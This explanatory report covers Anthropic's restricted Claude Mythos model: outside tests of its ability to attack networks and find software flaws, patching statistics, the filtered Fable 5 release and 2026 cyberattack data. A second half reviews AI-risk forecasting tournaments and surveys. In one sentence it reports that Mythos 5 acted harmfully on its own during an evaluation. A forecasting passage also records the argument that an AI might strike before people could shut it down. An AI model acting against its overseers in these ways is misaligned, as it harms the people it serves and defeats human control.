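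Nearly all of this criticism concerned the model's ability to find flaws. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic had worried most about the model's ability to turn flaws into exploits and combine them into complete attacks. Neither the curl scan nor Fort's experiment tested that ability, which Fort thought might set Mythos apart from other models. Anthropic contributed to the confusion by giving so much prominence in its announcement to the thousands of flaws.

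### What outside tests found

The AI Security Institute (AISI), a British government body that evaluates AI models, tested how well Mythos could carry out cyberattacks. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos succeeded on 73% of expert-level exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. These exercises test single skills, so AISI also used a simulated company network in which an attacker must complete 32 steps, from exploring the network to taking it over. AISI estimated that this would take a person 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all 32 steps, which it did in three of ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps per attempt, compared with 16 for Opus 4.6.

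The simulated network was easier to attack than many real ones because nobody was defending it and the model faced no penalty for setting off alarms. AISI concluded that Mythos could attack small, weakly defended networks on its own once it had access. That is enough to worry a small hospital or school, but AISI could not say whether Mythos would succeed against well-defended networks.

The best evidence of how well Mythos could find flaws in a large program comes from Mozilla. Firefox 150, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos had identified. Mozilla rated 180 of them high, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. It rated 80 moderate because a victim would also have to take unusual steps, and 11 low. Its engineers generally did not build exploits to check whether an attacker could use a flaw. They assumed certain kinds of crash could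 be dangerous and spent the time on repairs. The 180 flaws were therefore serious enough to fix quickly, but an attacker could not necessarily have used each one to break into a user's computer.

Mozilla had repaired only 22 vulnerabilities found with Opus 4.6 in an earlier version, Firefox 148. Anthropic cited the more than tenfold increase as evidence for Mythos. In the meantime, however, Mozilla had built a system that ran many searches at once, tested each suspected flaw automatically and removed duplicates. Mozilla credited both the models and this system for the improvement but did not say how much each contributed. The Next Web's *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos* quotes a statement in which Mozilla wrote that it had seen no bug that an elite human researcher could not have found. The speed was new, and it matters a great deal when elite researchers are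 scarce.

On 11 June 2026, Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* reviewed the public evidence and combined about fifteen tests, most of them on building exploits, into a single index. Scores had risen along a fairly straight line since early 2025, and Mythos was about seven months ahead of that line (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months). Developers would have reached its score around November if progress had continued at the earlier rate. GPT-5.5, OpenAI's leading public model at the time, was about three months ahead (interval: 1 to 5 months).

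Some critics had argued that GPT-5.5 matched Mythos and had been released to the public without causing a disaster. Epoch AI found two reasons the models seemed equal. Several testers had used an early version of Mythos, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners in April, and both models scored close to the maximum on some older tests. In AISI's tests, an earlier version of Mythos failed to complete a second simulated network, but the April version completed it in three of ten attempts. The seven-month figure is uncertain, but even the low end of the interval supports Anthropic's claim of an unusual advance in building exploits.

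Epoch AI could not determine whether Mythos was also much better at finding flaws. The number of serious vulnerabilities made public at 21 large organisations was 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% above it in May. But Project Glasswing had also brought a surge in spending, and a company that searches harder will find more flaws even with the same model. A fair comparison would give two models the same code and budget, then count the confirmed flaws each found. Epoch AI thought the clearest practical gains were fewer false alarms and better judgement of which flaws mattered, both of which save people time.

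### From found flaws to repaired ones

By late May, finding flaws was no longer the slowest part of the work. On 22 May, Anthropic reported that its partners had together found more than 10,000 high- or critical-severity vulnerabilities. It had also used Mythos to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects, which make their code public and often rely on volunteers to fix it.

| Open-source flaws, 22 May 2026 | Number |
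|---|---|
| Suspected flaws of any severity | 23,019 |
| Rated high or critical by Mythos | 6,202 |
| Of those, checked by people | 1,752 |
| Confirmed as real | 1,587 |
| Confirmed as high or critical | 1,094 |
| High or critical flaws disclosed to maintainers | 530 |
| Disclosed high or critical flaws already patched | 75 |

(The last two figures also include some flaws that people had not checked.)

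Only 14% of the disclosed serious flaws had a patch. Anthropic said the share could rise because many maintainers were still early in the usual 90-day period for repairs, and that some patches had probably gone uncounted because nobody announced them. But it admitted that it was adding to an overloaded system, and some maintainers had asked it to slow down. At curl, reports were arriving at twice the rate of 2025, more than one a day, and Stenberg was spending almost all his working time on them. Companies could patch their own code faster. Customers of a separate Anthropic product had used a weaker model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks.

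The security company VulnCheck audited Anthropic's public list of disclosures about five months after the launch. Garrity (2026) reported in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* that Anthropic's total was 26,153 suspected flaws, of which 2,736 had reached the list. Anthropic had marked 202 as fixed and had withdrawn 245. The fixed flaws were less than 1% of all the suspected flaws, but that figure is unfair to the project because people had not yet checked most of them. About 7% of the flaws on the list were fixed, which is still low.

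Garrity also found that Anthropic's dashboard showed 421 patched flaws, more than twice as many as the list. Nobody outside Anthropic could tell which count to trust. In 18 cases, somebody had repaired the flaw before Anthropic reported it.

The severity ratings looked less reliable as more people checked them. In April, Anthropic's contractors gave the same rating as the model in 89% of 198 reports. In May, people confirmed 62% of the flaws that Mythos had rated high or critical. Garrity's audit compared ratings for the same flaws and found that Claude had rated 91.5% of them high or critical, while the maintainers had rated 51.3% that way. These samples differ, and maintainers may play down flaws in their own work. Even so, the "thousands" of serious flaws in the April announcement probably included many that their maintainers would consider moderate or minor.

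Project Glasswing gave large companies a head start but helped volunteer projects much less, even though the companies depend on the volunteers' code. More free use of the model would not have solved this, because the projects lacked people to check reports and write fixes. Anthropic had given open-source groups $4 million for such work, compared with the $100 million it offered in free use.

### The release of Fable 5

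On 9 June, nine weeks after the announcement, Anthropic released a model of the same class, Claude Fable 5, to the public. It used the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, but filters sent risky requests about hacking, biology and some other subjects to the weaker Claude Opus 4.8. Vetted partners received Mythos 5, with some of these safeguards removed.

Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic releases its first Mythos-class model to the public*, quoted Dianne Penn, a product manager at Anthropic, as saying the company released Fable 5 because it was more confident in its safeguards. At least 95% of sessions ran without any request going to the weaker model. Penn acknowledged that the filters would sometimes block harmless work. This is a particular problem in security, where defenders and attackers may ask the same question. In October Anthropic expanded a programme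 that gives verified security professionals three levels of less restricted access.

The release of Fable 5 is not evidence that the April decision was a bluff, because Anthropic had said from the beginning that it wanted to release models of this class once it had suitable safeguards, and it continued to restrict the version with fewer filters. The speed of the release is harder to explain, because Anthropic wrote in its 22 May update that no company, itself included, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such models. It released Fable 5 18 days later. The filters may have passed their final tests in that time, but the company may also have accepted more risk than it had in April.

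A financial motive could explain almost anything Anthropic did, so it would be weak evidence for critics to cite against either decision. The April announcement brought enormous publicity, but withholding a model also costs a company sales. The June release came just over a week after Anthropic had confidentially filed for an initial public offering. How often skilled attackers got past the filters would be far better evidence about the June decision.

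Filters on Anthropic's servers also don't protect against a model that acts harmfully on its own, rather than because people misuse it. Mythos 5 did this during an evaluation in July.

### How the warnings compare with events

On 22 June the cybersecurity agencies of the Five Eyes countries (the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand) issued a joint warning. NSA's *Five Eyes Cyber Security Agencies Statement* (2026) predicts that advanced AI models will transform both attack and defence, and gives a timescale: "not years, it is months". CyberScoop reported that the agencies expected such hacking abilities to become widely available within the year, despite companies' attempts to restrict them. The statement cited no secret evidence, so the agencies may have known little more than the public did.

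Whether this forecast came true depends on what counts as widely available. Anyone could pay for Fable 5 from June, but it had filters. Users can run open-weight models without such filters. In October, Epoch AI estimated that these models were six to seven months behind the best closed ones in cybersecurity, which would put them at roughly the level closed models had reached in March or April. That estimate is too coarse to show whether an open model had matched Mythos, which appeared in April and was far better than the models of March. But it suggests that the head start was a matter of months, as Anthropic and the agencies had said.

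Evidence on the feared attacks is mixed. Stevenson (2026), in *Timeline of major 2026 cyberattacks as threats surge*, collected several measures for *Newsweek*.

| Measure | 2026 figure | Comparison with 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Flaws added to the US government's list of those attackers have used | 246 by 30 September | 245 in the whole year |
| Organisations named on ransomware gangs' websites, January to September | 7,561 | About 40% more |
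| Attempted attacks per organisation per week, October | 2,550 | 32% more |
| Data-breach reports published by US authorities, January to June | 5,429 | 16% fewer |
| Separate data breaches, January to June | 1,969 | About 10% fewer |

The first figure is closest to what Anthropic feared, because it counts flaws that somebody has exploited. At the same pace, the list would grow by about 330 in the full year, a third more than in 2025. But the figure does not show whether attackers used AI, and with so many more people searching for flaws, defenders may also have noticed more attacks. Ransomware gangs, which lock or steal a victim's data and demand payment, generally name on their websites only the victims who refuse. Many of the attempted attacks were automated scans that did not break into anything.

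The fall in breaches is weak evidence against the warning. Only 21 American states publish the reports they receive, and the figures end in June, when Fable 5 appeared. The figures are also a poor measure of severity. In April attackers broke into Canvas, an education platform, and claimed to have data on 275 million people, while public filings confirmed about 18,400. Depending on which number is right, the total harm in those six months was much greater or much smaller than the count of breaches suggests.

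Security specialists told Stevenson that most successful attacks still began with a stolen password or a convincing request for money, which are more ordinary methods than the warnings implied. In November intruders got into FIFA, football's governing body, apparently by posing as an employee. Repairing thousands of software flaws would not have kept them out. AI can make such deception easier, but a model's skill at exploiting software has little to do with it.

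A situation closer to the feared emergency arose in October with PHP, a programming language used by an estimated 70% of websites. Security researchers who had audited it with OpenAI and Google models reported two critical flaws, and its developers published emergency repairs on 21 October, according to The Next Web. Word of the flaws had leaked early. TechTarget's *PHP2Shell postmortem* (December 2026) describes how the BBC, the Wikimedia Foundation and others temporarily limited access to their sites because people feared that attackers using AI would strike before the repairs were in place.

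By 26 October, attackers had used the flaws to break into decoy servers that a researcher had left vulnerable, but SC Media UK had found no reports of mass exploitation. Quick repairs and temporary closures may have prevented much worse damage. Restricting Mythos could not keep AI from finding critical flaws, since the researchers had used other companies' models to find these.

Sean Lawson, who studies the language of cybersecurity at the University of Utah, argues that experts and officials have wrongly forecast a cyber catastrophe for thirty years, which is a reason to doubt the most dramatic warnings. In 2012, for example, Leon Panetta, then the American defence secretary, warned of a "cyber Pearl Harbor", but no attack on that scale followed. Computer failures are common, and organisations usually restore their systems before society breaks down.

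This record should lower estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, but it is weaker evidence about whether ordinary crime will increase. During those thirty years, few people could build advanced exploits, and many of them worked for governments that had reasons to hold back. A model that gives criminals the same skill removes part of that restraint. But past forecasters also thought their own technology was the exception, so under Lawson's argument, those who predict disaster must show that attackers now do more damage, not only that models score higher on tests.

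By December 2026, the forecast that such abilities would spread within months had largely come true. Some kinds of attack had become more common, but nobody had shown how much of the increase came from AI. CrowdStrike, a security company, had recorded an 89% rise in activity by attackers using AI in 2025, before Mythos appeared. Models of this kind had not clearly caused the severe fallout that Anthropic had described as possible. Eight months is too short to call the warning false, especially since defenders were repairing software throughout and the public version had filters. A better test will be possible once open models with the same skill have circulated for a year or two.

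Anthropic became more cautious again. On 30 November its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that the company had paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. In June, by contrast, it had released a model and promised to improve its filters afterwards. The pause does not prove that the filters on Fable 5 had failed, because a stronger model may need stronger filters.

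## Surveys and forecasting tournaments: how the numbers held up

When Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos in April 2026, it warned that the consequences of such models "could be severe". That warning is compatible with almost any outcome. A probability is easier to check against what happened. Over the past decade, several research groups have collected probability estimates about AI from hundreds or thousands of people.

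### How to score a forecast

The usual measure of a forecast is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability someone gave and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. For example, suppose Ana gives a 70% chance that a new model will pass a certain hacking test this year, and Ben gives 20%. If the model passes, Ana scores 0.09 and Ben scores 0.64.

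| | Ana (70%) | Ben (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| The model passes | (0.7 − 1)² = 0.09 | (0.2 − 1)² = 0.64 |
| The model fails | (0.7 − 0)² = 0.49 | (0.2 − 0)² = 0.04 |

Someone who always answers 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens. If Ana believes the chance is *q* but reports *p*, she should expect a score of (*p* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*), which is lowest, and therefore best, when she reports what she believes. Ben may have been unlucky on a single question, so researchers average the scores over many questions.

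Scoring forecasts against outcomes doesn't work for rare catastrophes. In 2022 one group of forecasters put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, and another put it at 3%. These forecasts can be scored only if humanity survives, and in that case their Brier scores will be about 0.00001 and 0.0009, both nearly perfect, even though one estimate is about eight times the other. Rejecting the 3% estimate at the usual 5% significance level would require observing 99 separate worlds that all reached 2100 safely.

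Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) named two obstacles in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*: feedback comes too slowly, and near-term events that reliably indicate the long-run outcome are hard to find. They proposed also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' answers, which researchers can check immediately.

### The tournament of 2022

The Forecasting Research Institute ran its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It recruited 80 specialists in subjects such as AI, nuclear weapons and biology, and 89 superforecasters, who had earned that name mostly with short-range predictions about politics and economics. Participants worked in teams, wrote out their reasons and could win money for persuading others. For questions about the years after 2030, the institute rewarded those who best predicted the other participants' answers.

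Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, gives the median forecasts. A catastrophe meant more than a tenth of humanity dying within five years, and extinction meant fewer than 5,000 people surviving.

| Event caused by AI | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe by 2030 | 0.01% | 0.35% |
| Catastrophe by 2050 | 0.73% | 5% |
| Catastrophe by 2100 | 2.13% | 12% |
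| Extinction by 2030 | 0.0001% | 0.02% |
| Extinction by 2050 | 0.03% | 1.1% |
| Extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | 3% |

The groups were much closer on nuclear war. Superforecasters thought a nuclear catastrophe by 2100 almost twice as likely as one caused by AI.

Different expectations about how soon powerful AI would arrive explain only part of the gap. In a survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI would exist by 2070. The superforecasters who replied raised their estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1%, and the experts raised theirs from 2% to 6%, still six times the superforecasters' estimate.

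In the teams' written reasons, sceptics argued that killing everyone would be extremely difficult because millions of people live in remote places and humans would defend themselves. Others replied that an AI system might need to succeed only once and might have reason to act against people before they could shut it down.

Neither group was a neutral sample. According to reader comments on the full report, posted below the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), about 42% of the experts had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Many members of that movement consider AI a leading threat to humanity. About half of the experts dropped out, compared with a fifth of the superforecasters. The experts who stayed may have been unusually worried about AI, while the superforecasters had earned their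 reputation on questions where dramatic change is rare.

Participants who were best at predicting other people's answers gave lower estimates of the risk. Hadshar is cautious about this result because the superforecasters did better mainly at predicting one another, and they are a small community that often discusses forecasts. The best-scoring fifth of the AI experts was five people.

### Why so few people changed their minds

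Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that neither side had materially changed the other's views after four months of discussion. They suggested that people look harder for evidence that confirms their views when events are unlikely to embarrass them. The strongest believers in AI risk gave extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years, which fits this explanation. They also overestimated how worried the other participants were.

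Some participants gave more ordinary reasons. One recalled waiting more than a week for replies from teammates, most of whom used anonymous usernames, and forgetting the subject by the time they came. Another had wanted to arrange calls because written comments seemed a poor way to discuss such complicated questions.

*Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* describes how the institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed especially strongly. The worried group put the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptical group put it at 0.12%. They looked for questions with an answer by 2030 that would change their minds, but one of the best they found would close the gap by only about one percentage point on average. Their medians were much closer for a broader set of severe harms over the next thousand years, at 30% for the sceptics and 40%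 for the worried group. Many sceptics therefore seem to have expected the danger to come later, which makes the disagreement over this century less fundamental than it looks.

### What the scoring of 2025 found

By 2025, the answers to 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI progress that occurred.

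| Outcome | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

If the Olympiad question is treated as a simple yes or no, these probabilities give Brier scores of about 0.95 and 0.84, far worse than the 0.25 for answering 50%. The four mistakes are not independent, because anyone who underestimated how quickly language models would improve was likely to make all of them.

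The forecasters overestimated progress in some other technologies. Both groups expected clean hydrogen to become much cheaper than it did, and expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 as they actually did.

Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate. Individual forecasters did no better than two simple rules, one assuming that nothing would change and the other that current trends would continue. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than individual forecasts, but it still did not beat the rule that extended current trends. Both rules had an advantage because many questions concerned unlikely events or things that change slowly.

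The institute also compared each participant's accuracy with their views on long-run danger, and the correlations were all close to zero. Neither the superforecasters' good record on politics nor the experts' smaller error about AI progress therefore shows which group was right about AI risk, which superforecasters rated low and experts rated high. The scored AI questions also concerned what AI could do, not what harm it would cause.

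### What AI researchers answered

The largest survey of AI researchers avoided one weakness of the tournament, which had few AI specialists. In October 2023 the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had recently published at leading AI conferences or in a leading journal. Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues first published the results in January 2024 as *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Between 38% and 51% of respondents, depending on the question, saw at least a 10% chance that advanced AI would cause something as bad as human extinction.

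The forecasts depended heavily on the question's wording. Respondents gave a 50% chance that machines would do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047. When the survey asked about every occupation instead, the date was 2116. These are nearly the same event, since a machine that can do every task can do every job. Grace and colleagues could not explain the gap of almost 70 years.

The form of the question changed the answers. Respondents who had to name the year by which machines would have a 50% chance of doing every task put it 17 years away. Others gave the probability for fixed years, and their answers implied 34 years. The median probability of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power was 5% for the question about AI in general, but 10% for the question about people being unable to control AI. Losing control is only one way AI could cause such an outcome,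 so the second figure should not be higher than the first.

An even larger effect appeared in a survey of the public that accompanied the 2022 tournament. People's estimates of extinction risk were about a million times lower when they answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", than in percentages. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute thought that experts and superforecasters would be less affected, but the institute had not tested this.

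About 15% of the researchers whom AI Impacts contacted replied. Grace and colleagues found that most of the groups they compared had responded at similar rates, which suggests little bias in the characteristics they could observe, but people worried about AI may still have been more willing to answer. The forecasts were also unstable: the date by which researchers expected machines to be able to do every task moved only one year earlier between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, then 13 years earlier in the year after ChatGPT appeared. The survey is good evidence that serious worry is common among AI researchers, but it does little to support any particular date or percentage.

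### The continuing panel

Since 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute has surveyed a standing panel of computer scientists, economists, policy researchers and people in industry, along with superforecasters and members of the public. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes the project, known as LEAP. Asking the same questions again shows whether people are changing their minds, and short-range forecasts can be scored while the panel is still running.

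When the panel launched, the institute misreported one of its forecasts. It had asked what percentage of panelists would choose "rapid progress" as the best description of AI in 2030, and it reported the average answer, 23%, as the probability of rapid progress. A predicted share of votes is different from a probability, because someone who is sure that 23 panelists in 100 will choose "rapid" can also be sure that most will not. After readers pointed this out, the institute corrected its report and its launch post, *Introducing LEAP*.

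In the spring of 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would be able to complete with 80% reliability by the end of the year, measured by the time a human expert would need. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened, and the median expert expected it to reach 3.4 hours. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the testing organisation METR reported 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos before the survey closed, so almost all of the increase expected by December had happened by May.

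An earlier forecast was also too slow. In 2025 the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve or help solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems, seven famous questions in mathematics, by 2040. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge of Anthropic proved one of them, the Riemann hypothesis, with Claude, and the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (November 2026). This doesn't make the 60% forecast wrong, but few of the experts can have expected a proof within about a year.

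The panel considered the danger from AI in May and June 2026. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) gives the experts' median estimates of the chance of a catastrophe, again meaning the death of more than a tenth of humanity, if AI progress until 2030 is slow and if it is rapid. The middle column gives their estimate without either assumption, which comes from *Automating Catastrophic Risk Forecasts* (2026).

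| AI-caused catastrophe | Slow progress | No assumption | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| By 2030 | 0.08% | 0.3% | 1% |
| By 2050 | 1% | 2% | 5% |
| By 2100 | 2% | 5% | 10% |

In the slow case, AI is still only a capable assistant in 2030, while in the rapid case it matches or beats the best people at mental and physical work. Forecasts for at most one of these cases can be checked against events. The same problem prevents anyone from checking the launch forecasts OpenAI collected for GPT-4.

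The experts' 5% for 2100 is less than half the 12% that AI experts gave in 2022, although AI had improved enormously in between. The most likely reason is that the institute recruited a different and broader group, so the lower figure does not show that experts became less worried. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports higher numbers from another panel of 272 experts, who gave each of 24 risks more than a 5% chance of causing catastrophic harm. The list included unemployment and environmental damage, so "catastrophic" almost certainly did not mean the death of a tenth of humanity in every case, and these percentages can't be compared directly with the institute's.

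Experts also expected rapid AI progress to bring benefits. In the next survey, described in *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness*, the median expert expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if progress was rapid and 1.65 million if it was slow. A government deciding whether to slow AI down would need to consider the forecasts of both harm and benefit.

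The institute now collects forecasts from AI models too. In September 2026 the median forecast from four leading models was a 6% chance of an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050, three times the experts' figure, although individual models' forecasts ranged from 1.5% to 7.5%. AI now matches the best human forecasters on ordinary questions, but Alexander (2026) wrote in *The AI Forecasting Agenda* that researchers still have to learn how far this success carries over to other kinds of questions. The models' record, like the superforecasters', is based on questions that were resolved quickly.

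### Where experts and the public differ

In 2024 the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, asked 5,410 adults and 1,013 AI experts in the United States many of the same questions. It published the results in April 2025. The LEAP surveys of 2026 allow a more recent comparison.

| Question | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| AI will have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years (Pew, 2024) | 56% | 17% |
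| The same (LEAP, 2026) | 57.5% | 42% |
| AI will lead to fewer jobs over 20 years (Pew, 2024) | 39% | 64% |
| Highly concerned about inaccurate information from AI (Pew, 2024) | 70% | 66% |
| AI will make people worse at forming meaningful relationships (LEAP, 2026) | 68.4% | 66.7% |
| Median chance by 2050 of an AI-driven event that kills 50 people or does $100 billion in damage (LEAP, 2026) | 62% | 35% |

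The public's higher figure in 2026 may come from differences between the surveys, so it does not show that Americans have become more positive about AI. Pew used a national sample and let people answer that good and bad effects would be about equal, while people who agree to take long forecasting surveys may differ from the average citizen. In both comparisons, however, experts were more optimistic overall than the public.

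The two groups largely agreed about false information and personal relationships. Their agreement about relationships is striking because the AI companies' first safety frameworks had no threshold for emotional reliance. Judging by the experts' views in 2026, the worry was not limited to laypeople, so that cannot be why developers left it out. Superforecasters were less pessimistic about relationships, with 50.9% expecting them to suffer.

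Experts and the public differed most clearly on work and everyday benefits. In the LEAP survey, 58.3% of experts thought AI would make people better at difficult decisions, compared with 36.9% of the public. Yet the experts also thought a major disaster much more likely than the public did. The experts' two views are compatible, since AI could do a lot of good and still contribute to a very bad accident or cyberattack within 25 years. Members of the public may have been thinking more about their jobs and their children than about power grid failures. A poll that asks only whether people are "concerned" about AI would not show this difference.

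### Forecasting abilities and forecasting harm

The record is reasonably clear that forecasters underestimated what AI would be able to do over three years, though some have done better over a single year. The website AI Digest collected forecasts for 2025, which Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* later analysed. According to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*, the median forecast was about right on test scores, too low on AI companies' revenue, and too high on how much the public would care about AI. Many respondents expected human-level AI fairly soon, which may have kept them from underestimating test scores but did not help them as much in predicting how customers and voters would react.

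The record on harm is much shorter, and its clearest error is in the other direction. Forecasters expected language models to help novices in the laboratory trial far more than the models did. The trial measured only one step towards harm, so it did not test a forecast of an actual attack.

It makes sense that the two records differ. Test scores have tended to rise as developers use more computing power and better methods, so a forecaster can predict them fairly well by extending a line on a graph. Forecasting harm also requires predicting what criminals will want, what defenders will do and whether victims will be fooled, with few past cases to learn from. Nobody has yet tested whether the people who are best at forecasting test scores are also good at forecasting harm. The near-zero correlations in the 2022 tournament do not settle this, because they compare people's accuracy with their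 opinions about long-run danger, not with the accuracy of those opinions.

Some of the LEAP questions will provide better evidence. The FBI recorded nearly $21 billion in losses from cybercrime in 2025. The median expert expected losses of $25 billion in 2026 if AI progress is slow and $31 billion if it is rapid. For 2031, the median forecasts were $46 billion with slow progress and $70 billion with rapid progress. The FBI's figures will show whether losses rose as much as the experts expected, but not how much of the rise came from AI.

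On another question, the median expert gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030. On 12 June 2026, two days after the survey closed, the American government ordered the suspension of all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this, because the question's wording covered only first releases and Anthropic had already released the models.
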